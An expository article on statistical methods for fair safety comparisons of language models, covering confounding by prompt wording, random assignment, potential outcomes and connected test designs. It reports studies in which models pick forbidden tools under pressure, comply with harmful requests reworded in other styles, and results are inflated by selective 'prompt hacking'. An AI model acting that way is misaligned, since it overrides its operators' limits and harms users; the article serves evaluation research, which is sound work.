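# Random Assignment of Prompts and Confounding in Safety Comparisons of Language Models

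## What a difference in failure rates can and cannot show

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model's responses contain something they should not, such as usable instructions for a crime or a lie to the user. The result is usually a failure rate, the share of responses that a judge labels as the unsafe behaviour under test. Developers and regulators compare these rates across models, and a reader who sees 20% for one model and 6% for another will tend to conclude that the first is less safe. That conclusion assumes that both models faced comparable prompts. If each model received a different kind of prompt, the wording may explain some or all of the gap, and it can even hide a gap in the opposite direction. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that the effects of two causes are mixed because the causes varied together in the data. The standard remedy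 is random assignment, in which chance decides which model receives which wording, so that the two are related only by accident.

### How an evaluation produces a failure rate

Every evaluation starts from a set of items. An item is the underlying request or scenario, such as a request for help with a phishing website, and a wording is one specific text that expresses it. Developers and evaluators often add a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the user's message. The model writes a response, and a judge (a person, a fixed rule or another language model) marks whether it is a failure. The evaluator then divides the number of failures by the number of responses to get the failure rate.

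In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write a system's response to a prompt P as R = L(P; φ), where L is the system and φ is its configuration. A judge J then assigns the response a 1 or a 0. The configuration includes the system prompt and settings such as the maximum response length, so two tests of the same model can differ in φ.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used 3,370 items from three public collections: 400 harmful requests, 450 requests of which some are unsafe and others only look dangerous, and 2,520 cases that mostly test how a model ranks instructions from different sources. They held the user's message fixed and changed only the system prompt. Each of eight families of system prompt had its own priority, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification,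 and came in three degrees of clarity and three variants. This made 72 conditions, or about 243,000 responses for a model tested on every item in every condition. The judge, a small language model, received only the response, so the instructions in the system prompt could not bias its labels. It labelled each response once under each of three versions of its own instructions.

Any of these choices can change the final number. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls the whole set of procedures the evaluation protocol. It advises evaluators to always score all models by the same criteria, but says they may need to tailor the prompt to a model to find out the best it can do. This is sensible for tests of capability, the guide's main subject. But most comparisons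 of failure rates test propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which the guide does not cover. In those comparisons, tailoring the prompt to each model adds a difference in prompts to the difference under study.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Even with the protocol fixed, one response is little evidence of how often a model fails. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a less likely token, and at temperature zero it always takes the most likely one.

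A language model's responses can vary by chance even at temperature zero, which in principle removes chance altogether. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending one large model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different responses. All the responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then diverged when 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. The responses differed because computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the batch size affects the order. When the researchers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

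A model's refusals can also vary when the same prompt is repeated. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times per model, at four temperatures with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts changed label at least once among refusal, partial help and full compliance. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still did, though part of that variation came from the judge. For one of the models, a single response matched the verdict of repeated sampling only 92.5% of the time. All four models are small by current standards, and the exact percentages may not hold for larger ones. But larger models should also fail on a given prompt with some probability, which an evaluator estimates by sampling many responses. This noise differs from confounding mainly in that it shrinks as the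 sample grows.

### Potential outcomes

To say what a fair comparison would measure, statisticians use the idea of a potential outcome. Write Y(m, p) for the result when model m receives prompt p: 1 if the response is a failure, 0 if it is not. The symbol stands for what would happen, whether or not anybody runs the test. With two models, A and B, and a plain and a pressured wording of one item, there are four potential outcomes:

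- Y(A, plain) and Y(A, pressured)
- Y(B, plain) and Y(B, pressured)

The effect of using model A instead of model B on the same prompt p is Y(A, p) − Y(B, p). The effect of using pressured instead of plain wording with the same model m is Y(m, pressured) − Y(m, plain). Because a model's responses to the same prompt vary, evaluators average over many items and responses. Each combination of a model and a prompt style is called a cell, and its failure rate is the average of Y(m, p) over all prompts of that style.

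The notation comes from statistical work on farm plots and patients. Fienberg and Tanur (1996) trace Jerzy Neyman's and Ronald Fisher's work on experiments to papers on agriculture that each published in 1923, and Fisher's work led to his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*. According to *The origin of randomization*, Fisher is widely credited as the first systematic advocate of randomisation. In the 1970s, Donald Rubin extended potential outcomes to studies without random assignment. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, apply the same framework to language models. They write Y(a) for the outcome if a developer set the system to choice a, where a might be a model or a prompt template. Y(m, p) splits that choice into two parts.

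A patient cannot both take a drug and go without it during the same weeks. Textbooks call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and *Potential outcomes and causal estimands* (2026), a set of lecture notes, derives from it the rule that nobody can estimate a treatment's effect on one individual. With a language model, an evaluator can open a fresh session and send the same model the second wording, with nothing carried over from the first. Each response still happens only once, but the evaluator can measure all four combinations of model and wording. When a safety comparison lacks two of them, it is usually because nobody ran those tests.

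### Two models, two prompt styles

Suppose models A and B have the following failure rates on plain and pressured prompts. Plain prompts give neutral instructions, and pressured prompts push for a result, for instance by stressing a deadline.

| | Plain prompts | Pressured prompts | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Model B | 6% | 30% | 18% |

An evaluator who does not know these figures tests A with only pressured prompts and B with only plain prompts, collecting 1,000 responses from each. A fails 200 times and B fails 60 times. The gap is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 17, and is statistically significant by any routine test. The evaluator reports that A is the less safe model. But B fails more often than A under both plain and pressured prompts. On an equal mix of the two styles, B's failure rate is 6 points higher.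 B would also fail more often on any other mix given to both models, though the margin would differ.

The evaluator observed a failure rate of 6% for B on plain prompts and 20% for A on pressured prompts. A's rate on plain prompts would be 4%, so replacing B with A lowers the rate by 2 points, and switching A to pressured prompts raises it by 16. The observed difference of 14 points is the sum of these two effects, which cannot be separated using only the two observed rates. Collecting more responses in the same way does not help. With 100,000 responses per model, the interval narrows to between 13.7 and 14.3 points, but it still estimates the combined effect of the model and the prompts. Frauen and colleagues make the same point about a judge with a built-in preference for long answers, where extra judged examples only make the biased estimate more precise.

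The four rates are invented, but similar pressure does substantially change real models' failure rates. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models a task with a safe tool and a forbidden one, either of which was supposed to complete it, and then sent increasingly urgent messages. Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 chose the forbidden tool in about 2.2% of scenarios. At the highest pressure, the average across all the models was 46.9%. An evaluator who compared o3's score without pressure to a rival's score under full pressure would credit o3 with a difference that pressure had partly produced. Some models' rates also rose faster than others', as B's rises faster than A's in the table. Models can differ greatly even without pressure, and Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, chose the forbidden tool in 57.8% of scenarios under that condition.

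These figures overstate the effect of wording alone. The safe tool in the experiment always returned an error, so the models under pressure had also seen it fail repeatedly. The messages accumulated within a single conversation, and the score counts a forbidden choice at any point up to then, so a model at full pressure had up to 156 turns in which to fail, compared with 12 at zero pressure.

### How prompts and models come to vary together

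Lopsided tests like the one in the example tend to arise unintentionally, from choices that each look reasonable. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a methodological article on language models in psychology, describes a study by Li and Qi that used a model to simulate Chinese and American subjects. They prompted the Chinese subjects in Chinese and the American ones in English. That seems natural, but it meant that any difference between the groups could come from the simulated culture or from the language of the prompt. To separate the two, the study would have needed all four combinations of language and identity.

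Records of ordinary use have the same defect on a larger scale. Many services route each query to one of several models, and if the harder queries go to the larger model, it will look worse in the logs than it is. Frauen and colleagues work through this case. When users choose the model themselves, the traits that lead them to pick it can also affect how their results score, so raw averages compare two different populations of users (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026, *The Partial Testimony of Logs*). A small randomised experiment can break this link because it overrides the user's choice.

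In the two-model example, a coin toss before each request could decide whether the model gets a plain or a pressured prompt. Out of 1,000 requests to each model, about 500 would carry plain prompts and about 500 pressured ones. Model A would then fail about 20 times on the plain prompts and 100 times on the pressured ones, or 12% overall. Model B would fail about 30 and 150 times, or 18% overall. A single run will differ slightly from these figures because coin tosses do not split exactly evenly and responses vary. Over many repetitions, the measured difference between the two failure rates averages out to the true difference, so statisticians call it unbiased.

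### Describing, inferring and judging

The evaluator in the example correctly recorded that model A failed on 200 of 1,000 pressured prompts and model B failed on 60 of 1,000 plain ones. Chouldechova and colleagues would call this a descriptive claim. They distinguish it from inferential and evaluative claims using an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures are indisputable as a description of the patients in the trial. The claim that the treatment would raise survival among patients in general is inferential. The claim that the treatment is superior is evaluative, because it also depends on side effects and perhaps cost.

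The estimand is the quantity that a comparison is meant to estimate, and the estimate is the number calculated from the data. For models A and B, a reasonable estimand is the difference between their failure rates on an equal mix of styles, which is −6 points. The evaluator's +14 is a poor estimate of it, no matter how many responses it is based on. Sometimes the two sides of a comparison have different estimands. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two methods for breaking a model's safeguards, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method effectively counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while the second got only one response per request. A request that draws a harmful response only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 attempts.

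A difference in failure rates on the prompts in a test may not extend to similar prompts. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that universe, so two models may differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. The same holds for failure rates. Random assignment of prompts does not solve this problem, because it balances only the wordings included in the test.

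A difference in failure rates is not enough to show that one model is safer. That conclusion also depends on what counts as a failure, and a definition can be exact but worthless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule that treats any response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. The conclusion also depends on the judge, whose errors may affect one model more than the other, and on what the failure rate leaves out. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal, although the two are very different for a user. A model that refused every request would have a failure rate of zero on harmful items but would be useless, which is why some test collections include safe requests that only sound dangerous.

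## Which effect of the model is being asked about

To define "the effect of the model", an evaluator has to specify what changes when model A replaces model B, because a model's name covers many components, and which prompts to compare the models on. Random assignment gives a fair estimate of an effect that the evaluator has already defined, so it cannot settle either question.

### A model is a bundle

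A named model is a package that includes a network with a particular architecture (its structure) and size, usually counted in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The network has been shaped by the text it learned from and by later safety training that taught it to refuse some requests. The package also includes a chat template, which is the fixed format that marks where each speaker's turn begins, and often a system prompt from the vendor. If an evaluator randomly assigns the same mix of prompts to A and B, the gap in failure rates is the effect of swapping one whole package for the other. A company choosing between two products needs to know this effect, since it cannot buy A's architecture with B's safety training. But the evaluator cannot conclude from this comparison that A's architecture or size caused the gap.

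Models with the same architecture and size can have very different failure rates. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on a public collection of harmful requests. The base version, which had no training as an assistant, gave harmful help on 39.0% of them. After the full course of later training, the instruction-following version failed on 3.9% and the version built to reason at length failed on 7.6%. One experimental version, trained by reward directly from the base, failed on 55.7%. The researchers do not attribute the gap between 3.9% and 7.6% to reasoning, because those two versions also differed in their training data and objectives.

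Settings outside the network can also affect the failure rate. The open Qwen3 models have a switch that makes them write out their reasoning before they answer. When Latif and colleagues turned it on without changing the parameters, the failure rate rose at all four sizes they tried. It rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the one with 8 billion, though chance could explain the smaller increase. Comparisons between sizes are harder to interpret because the two smaller models ran at 16-bit precision and the two larger ones in a compressed 4-bit form. The drop from 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 18.9% at 4 billion could therefore reflect size, precision or both.

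Comparisons between vendors confound even more factors. According to *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), the safest flagship models use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only part of the network runs for each token, but the effect of that architecture on safety is still unclear. A developer with the means to train such a model may also spend more on safety training, and a table of failure rates cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training. The same paper found no consistent relation between size and safety, although larger models were more vulnerable to attack in most of the open model families it covers.

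### Isolating the architecture

To learn what architecture does, a developer would train two networks with different structures but the same data, training budget, safety training and software. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to this at a realistic scale in *Olmo Hybrid*. Olmo 3 7B is a transformer, so its layers use attention, which lets each token draw directly on earlier ones. The team trained a counterpart in which three quarters of the layers instead keep a fixed-size running summary and update it at every token. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3 7B, and its training largely followed the original's.

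Some differences remained. The team adjusted the shape of the network, doubled the batch size in one phase of training, used a different method for handling long texts and added examples of tool use to a later phase. The hybrid's scores also fell steeply unless the software running it had particular settings, so an evaluator who didn't use them could easily have blamed the architecture for a software problem. Merrill and colleagues compared the two models on knowledge, mathematics, code and similar tests, and left safety to future work.

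Evidence on how architecture affects one kind of error comes from much smaller models. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared five pairs of existing models with roughly 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One model in each pair came from the Pythia family, which uses attention, and the other from the Mamba family, which keeps a running summary. Both families were trained on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way. The researchers asked each model about 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia, after showing it a passage with a false answer planted among unrelated true statements. They used six such passages for each fact, making 666 items.

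The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood on 650 items and the largest Mamba model on 566. At 1.4 billion parameters, the counts were 648 and 186. The gap persisted on facts that both models in a pair had answered correctly without the passage, so it did not arise just because Mamba knew more. When the researchers asked the two largest models 200 hard questions with no passage, each got only 3 right. Architecture thus affected how the models handled a misleading text but made no visible difference to what they could recall, although a difference would be hard to detect with scores so close to zero.

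Training settings and other parts of the network also differed within each pair, so Sadi and colleagues attribute the effect to the architecture family and not to attention alone. On the longer passages, Mamba repeated the falsehood at rates of 50.8%, 70.9%, 29.4% and 76.3%, in order of increasing model size. This uneven pattern suggests that the particulars of each training run mattered too. The prompt also told the models to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated the falsehood was following instructions. None of these models had received safety training, so the study is a poor guide to refusals.

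Refusal may depend less on architecture. Earlier work found that a single direction in a transformer's internal activity governs whether it refuses. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that this direction carries over to a model with a different architecture once the researchers rotate one model's internal space to line up with the other's. Using the direction to strengthen refusals made attacks less successful in all four architecture families tested. Safety training may therefore produce a similar mechanism in each. These results do not measure how often two models that differ only in architecture refuse.

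### Whether architecture can be a cause

Some statisticians would ask whether an architecture can have an effect at all. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, held that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment are causes. He and Donald Rubin used the motto "no causation without manipulation", which Greiner quotes in *Causation and Manipulation*. Under this rule, coaching can cause a student's exam result because the same student could have gone without it, but being a woman cannot, because changing an attribute means that the student is no longer the same unit. On this view, a claim that an attribute "causes" something means only that the two go together.

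In comparisons of language models, what counts as a cause depends on the unit, Holland's term for whatever receives the treatment. When an evaluator compares models A and B, the unit is a request. The evaluator could send any request to either model, so the choice of model is a cause. The architecture of a finished model is an attribute, because nobody can remove the attention from a trained Pythia model and still have the same model. But if the unit is a training project, with its data, budget and methods, architecture is a treatment, because the developer could have trained a network with a different architecture, as Merrill and colleagues did.

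This choice of unit changes the sample size. If an evaluator collects 10,000 responses from each of two models, the comparison between those models has 10,000 responses per model, but the comparison between their architectures has only one training project per architecture. A second training run with a different random start might have produced a different failure rate, and collecting more responses from the first run would not reveal that. Likewise, Sadi and colleagues have five comparisons of architecture, however many facts they test.

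Holland also stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. "The effect of attention" is undefined until someone names the alternative, which might be Mamba's running summary or the mixture of layers in Olmo Hybrid. Similarly, the effect of safety training could be relative to no safety training or to a rival's version.

Not everyone accepts the rule. *Non-Manipulable Causes* (Lewis, 2026) summarises a 2018 reply by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that a causal model can define the effect of race or gender even though no experimenter could assign them. This dispute matters little for architecture, which developers can and do change.

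### Three gaps between the same two models

An evaluator who only wants to compare A and B as whole packages still has to choose the prompts, and that choice can change the size of the gap between them. In the Pythia and Mamba study, when the passage was nine lines long, the two largest models repeated the falsehood on 99.7% and 93.7% of items, a gap of 6 points. When it was 31 lines long, the rates were 95.5% and 76.3%, a gap of 19 points. In a pilot with short passages and more familiar facts, both models repeated the falsehood every time, so there was no gap. Each result correctly describes the difference between the models on its own set of prompts.

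Write r(m, w) for the failure rate of model m under wording w, which is the average of Y(m, w) over items and repeated responses. The fixed-wording gap compares the two models on a single wording:

Δ(w) = r(A, w) − r(B, w)

If each prompt style in the running example counts as one wording, the gap is 4 − 6 = −2 points on the plain wording and 20 − 30 = −10 points on the pressured one. A negative gap means A fails less often.

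The average gap covers a whole population of wordings. Each wording gets a weight π(w), and the weights add up to 1:

Δ(π) = Σ π(w) × [r(A, w) − r(B, w)]

With equal weights on plain and pressured wording, the average gap is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−10) = −6 points. If nine requests in ten are plain, it is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−10) = −2.8 points. An average gap reported without its weights is therefore ambiguous. The weights might come from records of real use or from a judgement about which situations matter most. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly want evaluators to specify the distribution of harmful requests that a test collection is supposed to represent, because a failure rate is an estimate for that distribution.

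The chosen-prompt gap gives each model its own wording, which some rule picks out:

Δ(chosen) = r(A, w_A) − r(B, w_B)

Capability tests usually give each model the prompt on which it scores highest. A safety evaluator may instead choose the wording on which each model fails most often, w_A for model A and w_B for model B. The worst-prompt gap is the difference between the two models' failure rates on these wordings. It matters when somebody is trying to make the model fail, because an attacker who can try many wordings will settle on whichever works. An average over ordinary wordings is a poor measure of how well the model withstands such an attack.

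The average gap and the worst-prompt gap can point in opposite directions. Suppose the evaluator adds a third wording to the running example, which presents the request as part of a story:

| | Plain | Pressured | Story | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 20% | 36% | 20% | 36% |
| Model B | 6% | 30% | 27% | 21% | 30% |
| Gap (A − B) | −2 | −10 | +9 | −1 | +6 |

Model A now fails slightly less often than B on average, but its worst wording has a failure rate 6 points higher than B's worst wording. A developer who expects ordinary users would lean towards A, and one who expects determined attackers would prefer B.

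Real models can comply with harmful requests far more often under the worst prompts than under ordinary ones. Latif and colleagues ran 17 model configurations on harmful requests reworded in 20 styles. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and with 91.5% under the style that worked best against it. VibeThinker-3B, a small model trained for reasoning, complied with at most 58.8% under any style. The researchers point out that these maxima describe the most effective styles they tested and are not rates to expect in deployment.

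A maximum also depends on how thorough the search for it was, since adding a 21st style can raise it but never lower it. The worst-prompt gap is a fair comparison only if the search was equally thorough for both models. A comparison that uses prompts found by attacking only one of them does not meet this condition.

The worst-prompt gap differs from the lopsided test in the running example, although each model is judged on its own prompts in both. Measuring the worst-prompt gap requires trying every wording on both models and then applying the same rule to each, and the evaluator in the example did neither.

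### When the prompt is part of the effect

Whether different prompts spoil a comparison depends on why they differ. Suppose one team tests model A with its usual pressured prompts, and another tests model B with its usual plain ones. The prompt is a confounder here because the prompts differ due to the teams' habits rather than the models, and each team would keep its prompts if they swapped models.

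Suppose a company adopts model A, finds that it tends to ignore neutral instructions, and rewrites its system prompt to put more pressure on the model. The company would have kept the plain prompt if it had adopted model B, so the pressured prompt is a consequence of choosing A. Statisticians call the prompt a mediator in this case, because the choice of model affects the failure rate partly through it.

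Write W(m) for the prompt that the company would end up using with model m. The total effect of choosing A over B lets the prompt change along with the model:

Total effect = E[Y(A, W(A))] − E[Y(B, W(B))]

Here E stands for the average over items and responses. The controlled direct effect holds the prompt at one wording w for both models:

Controlled direct effect at w = E[Y(A, w)] − E[Y(B, w)]

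The controlled direct effect is the fixed-wording gap. The total effect is a chosen-prompt gap whose rule is to use whatever prompt the company would really have written.

If the company would use pressured prompts with A and plain prompts with B, the total effect is 20 − 6 = +14 points. The evaluator in the running example reported this figure, and it is correct for this company, because adopting A will bring 14 points more failures than adopting B. The controlled direct effects are still −2 and −10 points, so A is the safer model on any given prompt. The company could therefore also adopt A and forbid pressured prompts, which gives a failure rate of 4%, if A performs well enough under plain instructions.

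Random assignment of prompts cannot estimate the total effect, because it removes the model's influence on which prompt people would use with it. An experiment on the total effect would assign models at random to development teams, let each team tune its prompt in the usual way, and count the failures of the finished products. That would cost far more than an ordinary evaluation, because each unit would be a team rather than a request.

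In records of real use, the prompt can be both a confounder and a mediator. Banks might prefer model A and also write strict system prompts for any model they use. They might then adjust those prompts to suit A. Comparing the models on identical prompts removes the effects of both the banks' strictness and the adjustments, while comparing raw failure rates keeps both.

Architecture raises the same issue. Merrill and colleagues gave their hybrid later training designed for the original transformer. Afterward, the hybrid trailed the transformer by 12.0 points on a set of reasoning problems and led by 13.0 on a test of chat quality. The team expects that adapting the training data to the hybrid could improve its weak results. Comparing the two models under the same training estimates a controlled direct effect of the architecture. A developer who switched to the hybrid permanently would adapt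 the training, so the total effect of switching could be quite different.

### One common prompt or a tuned prompt for each model

Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt, and some researchers think this is a mistake. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimization before Evaluation* that companies commonly tune the prompt to the model they use. A company that wants to know which model will serve it best should therefore compare the models after tuning the prompt to each one, which measures a chosen-prompt gap.

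They tested this on five anonymised models from 2024 and eight datasets, three public and five from business software. For each model and dataset, an automatic optimiser proposed new instructions and kept a proposal only if it scored higher on a separate validation set. The researchers then compared the ranking of the models before and after tuning using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.23, which means that, ties aside, about six of the ten pairs of models kept their order. On the public datasets only, the researchers also had the optimiser choose worked examples to include in the prompt, and the average was 0.36. On a test of school mathematics, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place.

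The researchers ran each optimisation only once. A second run might have changed the order of the models again, especially those with nearly equal scores, so some of the disagreement between rankings may be noise.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, ran six models on seven benchmarks using five prompting methods, from a benchmark's standard prompt to automatic selection of instructions and examples. Using each model's best method instead of the standard prompt raised accuracy by about 6 points on average and changed the ranking on five benchmarks. On the reasoning test MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt but trailed it by 78.4% to 80.6% when each model used its best method. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so neither lead is clear. The change was more convincing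 on school mathematics, where GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash by 81.1% to 84.0% with the standard prompt but led by 90.7% to 84.2% with the best methods.

But both reversals also occurred when every model got the same prompt. One of the five methods asked every model to reason step by step, and with that instruction Claude 3.7 Sonnet led o3 Mini by 79.7% to 76.2%, and GPT-4o led Gemini 2.0 Flash by 90.7% to 83.1%. Across all models and benchmarks, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the automatic optimisers added only another 0.1 points. Much of this evidence therefore supports using a better common prompt, or several common prompts, as strongly as it supports tuning each model separately.

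A common prompt also has the advantage of penalizing models that perform well only after careful prompt tuning, which their users would have to do. Aali and colleagues quote the designers of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, who chose simple prompts to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations".

It is also hard to tune prompts equally well for every model. A vendor may spend weeks on the prompt for its own model and an afternoon on the prompts for its rivals' models. Even when every model's prompt is tuned by the same procedure, the procedure can suit some models better than others. Sadjoli and colleagues used GPT-4o to criticise the prompts of all five models, and its suggestions may have helped some models more than others. On one dataset, the method that also chose examples failed to produce a new prompt for one of the models.

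Choosing a prompt by its test result also distorts that result. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10% under each of twenty wordings, and an evaluator collects 100 responses to each. By chance alone, the lowest of the twenty measured rates will typically be about 5% and the highest about 16%. A vendor who reports the lowest understates the failure rate by half, and a critic who reports the highest overstates it by more than half. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the wording on one set of items and measuring the failure rate on another. Both teams kept the test questions away from their optimisers, but Aali and colleagues then used test scores to pick the best of the five methods for each model, which probably inflates the tuned results slightly.

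In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured how far such choices can change models' ranks on a leaderboard. They tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, on 11 datasets with about 40 prompts for each. When one model got its best prompts and its rivals kept the default ones, it could rise from fifth place to third. When the rivals got their worst prompts instead, any of the six could come first, including the one that normally came last. Contributors to a public leaderboard set only their own prompts, so the second scenario is an upper limit there, but a vendor who publishes its own comparison controls all the prompts.

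Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call the selective reporting of a favourable prompt "prompt hacking", and note that it can be innocent, since a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. Most of the models they studied had published scores above the median across the prompts, although some default prompts made a model look much worse than it usually was. That second finding supports the complaint about relying on one fixed prompt. They propose testing every model on many prompts and reporting the spread, which amounts to an average gap with more detail. Aali and colleagues also want leaderboards to show results under several prompts, and warn that tuning invites gaming unless evaluators report how much they searched.

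All three papers measure capability rather than safety. In a capability test, the vendor, the customer and the evaluator agree that the best prompt is the one with the highest score. In a safety test, a vendor may tune the system prompt to reduce failures, a customer may tune it for useful work without regard to failures, and an attacker will search for the wording that causes the most failures. These choices lead to three different chosen-prompt gaps, so an evaluator who tunes the prompts in a safety comparison has to say whose choice the tuning imitates. The customer's gap is the hardest to predict from existing results, because none of the three papers tested whether prompts tuned for useful work make a model fail more or less often.

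## Benchmarks that give each model its own prompts

The design in the running example is confounded because each model received only its own style of prompt, so no analysis of the results can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt. A few extra tests can often fix this by linking the models through shared prompts, provided that changing the prompt changes every model's failure rate by the same amount.

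### Why the results fit many explanations

The simplest way to explain a failure rate is as a sum of three parts:

r(m, s) = μ + α(m) + β(s)

Here r(m, s) is the failure rate of model m on prompt style s, μ is a baseline, α(m) is the effect of the model and β(s) is the effect of the style. The effects have meaning only relative to a reference, so the evaluator sets the effects of one model and one style to zero. With k models and k styles, this leaves one baseline, k − 1 model effects and k − 1 style effects, or 2k − 1 unknowns. A confounded design supplies only k failure rates, one per model, which is k − 1 fewer than the number of unknowns. This gap grows by one with each added model that has its own prompt style, from one with two models to nine with ten.

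In the running example, let model B and plain prompts be the reference, so the baseline is B's failure rate of 6% on plain prompts. A's rate of 20% on pressured prompts equals 6 + α + β, so the evaluator learns only that α and β sum to 14. The table shows two of the many pairs with that sum.

| Effect of model A | Effect of pressure | B, plain (tested) | A, pressured (tested) | A, plain (untested) | B, pressured (untested) |
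|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +14 | 0 | 6% | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| −6 | +20 | 6% | 20% | 0% | 26% |

Both rows match the tested cells exactly and differ only in the two cells that nobody tested. In the top row, A is far less safe than B and pressure makes no difference. In the bottom row, A is safer than B and pressure raises both models' failure rates by 20 points.

The same argument works for any number of models. If a set of effects fits the results, we can add a number d to the effect of any model other than the reference and subtract d from the effect of its prompt style. The predicted failure rate of every tested cell stays the same, because that model received only that style and no other model received it. The chance of seeing a given number of failures in a cell depends only on the cell's failure rate, so the old and new effects predict identical results at any sample size. Failure rates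 must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits A's effect to between −6 and +20 points if effects add, but the effect could still be positive or negative.

The true rates in the untested cells were 4% for A and 30% for B, so neither row's predictions are correct. Pressure raises the failure rate by 16 points for A and 24 for B, and no single prompt effect can match both. The bottom row does give the right averages, since A fails 6 points less often than B across the two styles and pressure adds 20 points across the two models. But the evaluator had no evidence in the data for preferring that row.

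Statistical software can hide the problem, because the program's settings, rather than the responses, determine how much of the difference it attributes to the model. When two variables always change together, many regression programs drop one of them and still produce a result. If the program drops the prompt, it reports a model effect of +14 points. Other programs penalise large effects to keep estimates stable, and a penalty that treats both effects alike would split the 14 points into 7 for the model and 7 for the prompt.

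### Linking models through shared prompts

Adding one cell, A on plain prompts, would repair the two-model design. A's failure rate of 4% there would show that it fails 2 percentage points less often than B on that style. With k models and k styles, the evaluator needs at least k − 1 cells beyond the original k, and not every choice of k − 1 cells is enough.

A design can be drawn as a network, with a point for each model and each prompt style, and a line between a model and a style whenever the evaluator has tested that combination. The design is connected if the lines provide a route from every point to every other. Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, proved that additive effects have a unique estimate when the network is connected, as long as any further variables are not redundant. Their examples are wages explained by worker and employer, and test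 scores explained by student and teacher. The same mathematics applies to failure rates explained by model and prompt. If the network falls into separate pieces, each piece needs its own reference, and nobody can compare effects across pieces.

A design can have more cells than unknowns and still be disconnected. Suppose an evaluator tests models A and B on styles 1 and 2, and models C and D on styles 3 and 4. This gives eight failure rates for seven unknowns, but no chain of shared styles connects A to C. The evaluator has more data than needed to compare A with B and C with D, but cannot compare A with C.

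The next design has only five cells but is connected. (The models and rates are new.)

| | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 12% | untested |
| Model B | untested | 18% | 25% |
| Model C | untested | untested | 22% |

A's average failure rate is 8.5% and C's is 22%, so A looks safer by 13.5 points. But A and C have no style in common, and C received only the style on which B failed most. They can be compared through B, which shares a style with each. On style 2, A fails 12% of the time and B fails 18%, so A's rate is 6 points lower than B's. On style 3, B fails 25% of the time and C fails 22%, so B's rate is 3 points higher than C's. If model and style effects add, A's rate is therefore 3 points lower than C's (−6 + 3 = −3), and most of the raw gap came from the prompts.

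If a change of style adds the same number of points to every model's failure rate, the five rates also determine the empty cells. A's failure rate rises by 7 points from style 1 to style 2, and B's rises by 7 points from style 2 to style 3. A would therefore fail on 19% of style 3 prompts and C on 8% of style 1 prompts, and the gap between A and C would be 3 points on every style.

An indirect comparison is less precise than a direct one because it uses more cells, and each adds sampling error. With 1,000 responses per cell, the gap of −3 points has a 95% margin of about 4.8 points, so the evaluator could not rule out that A is slightly worse than C. Testing A and C directly on style 3 with the same number of responses per cell would reduce the margin to about 3.5 points.

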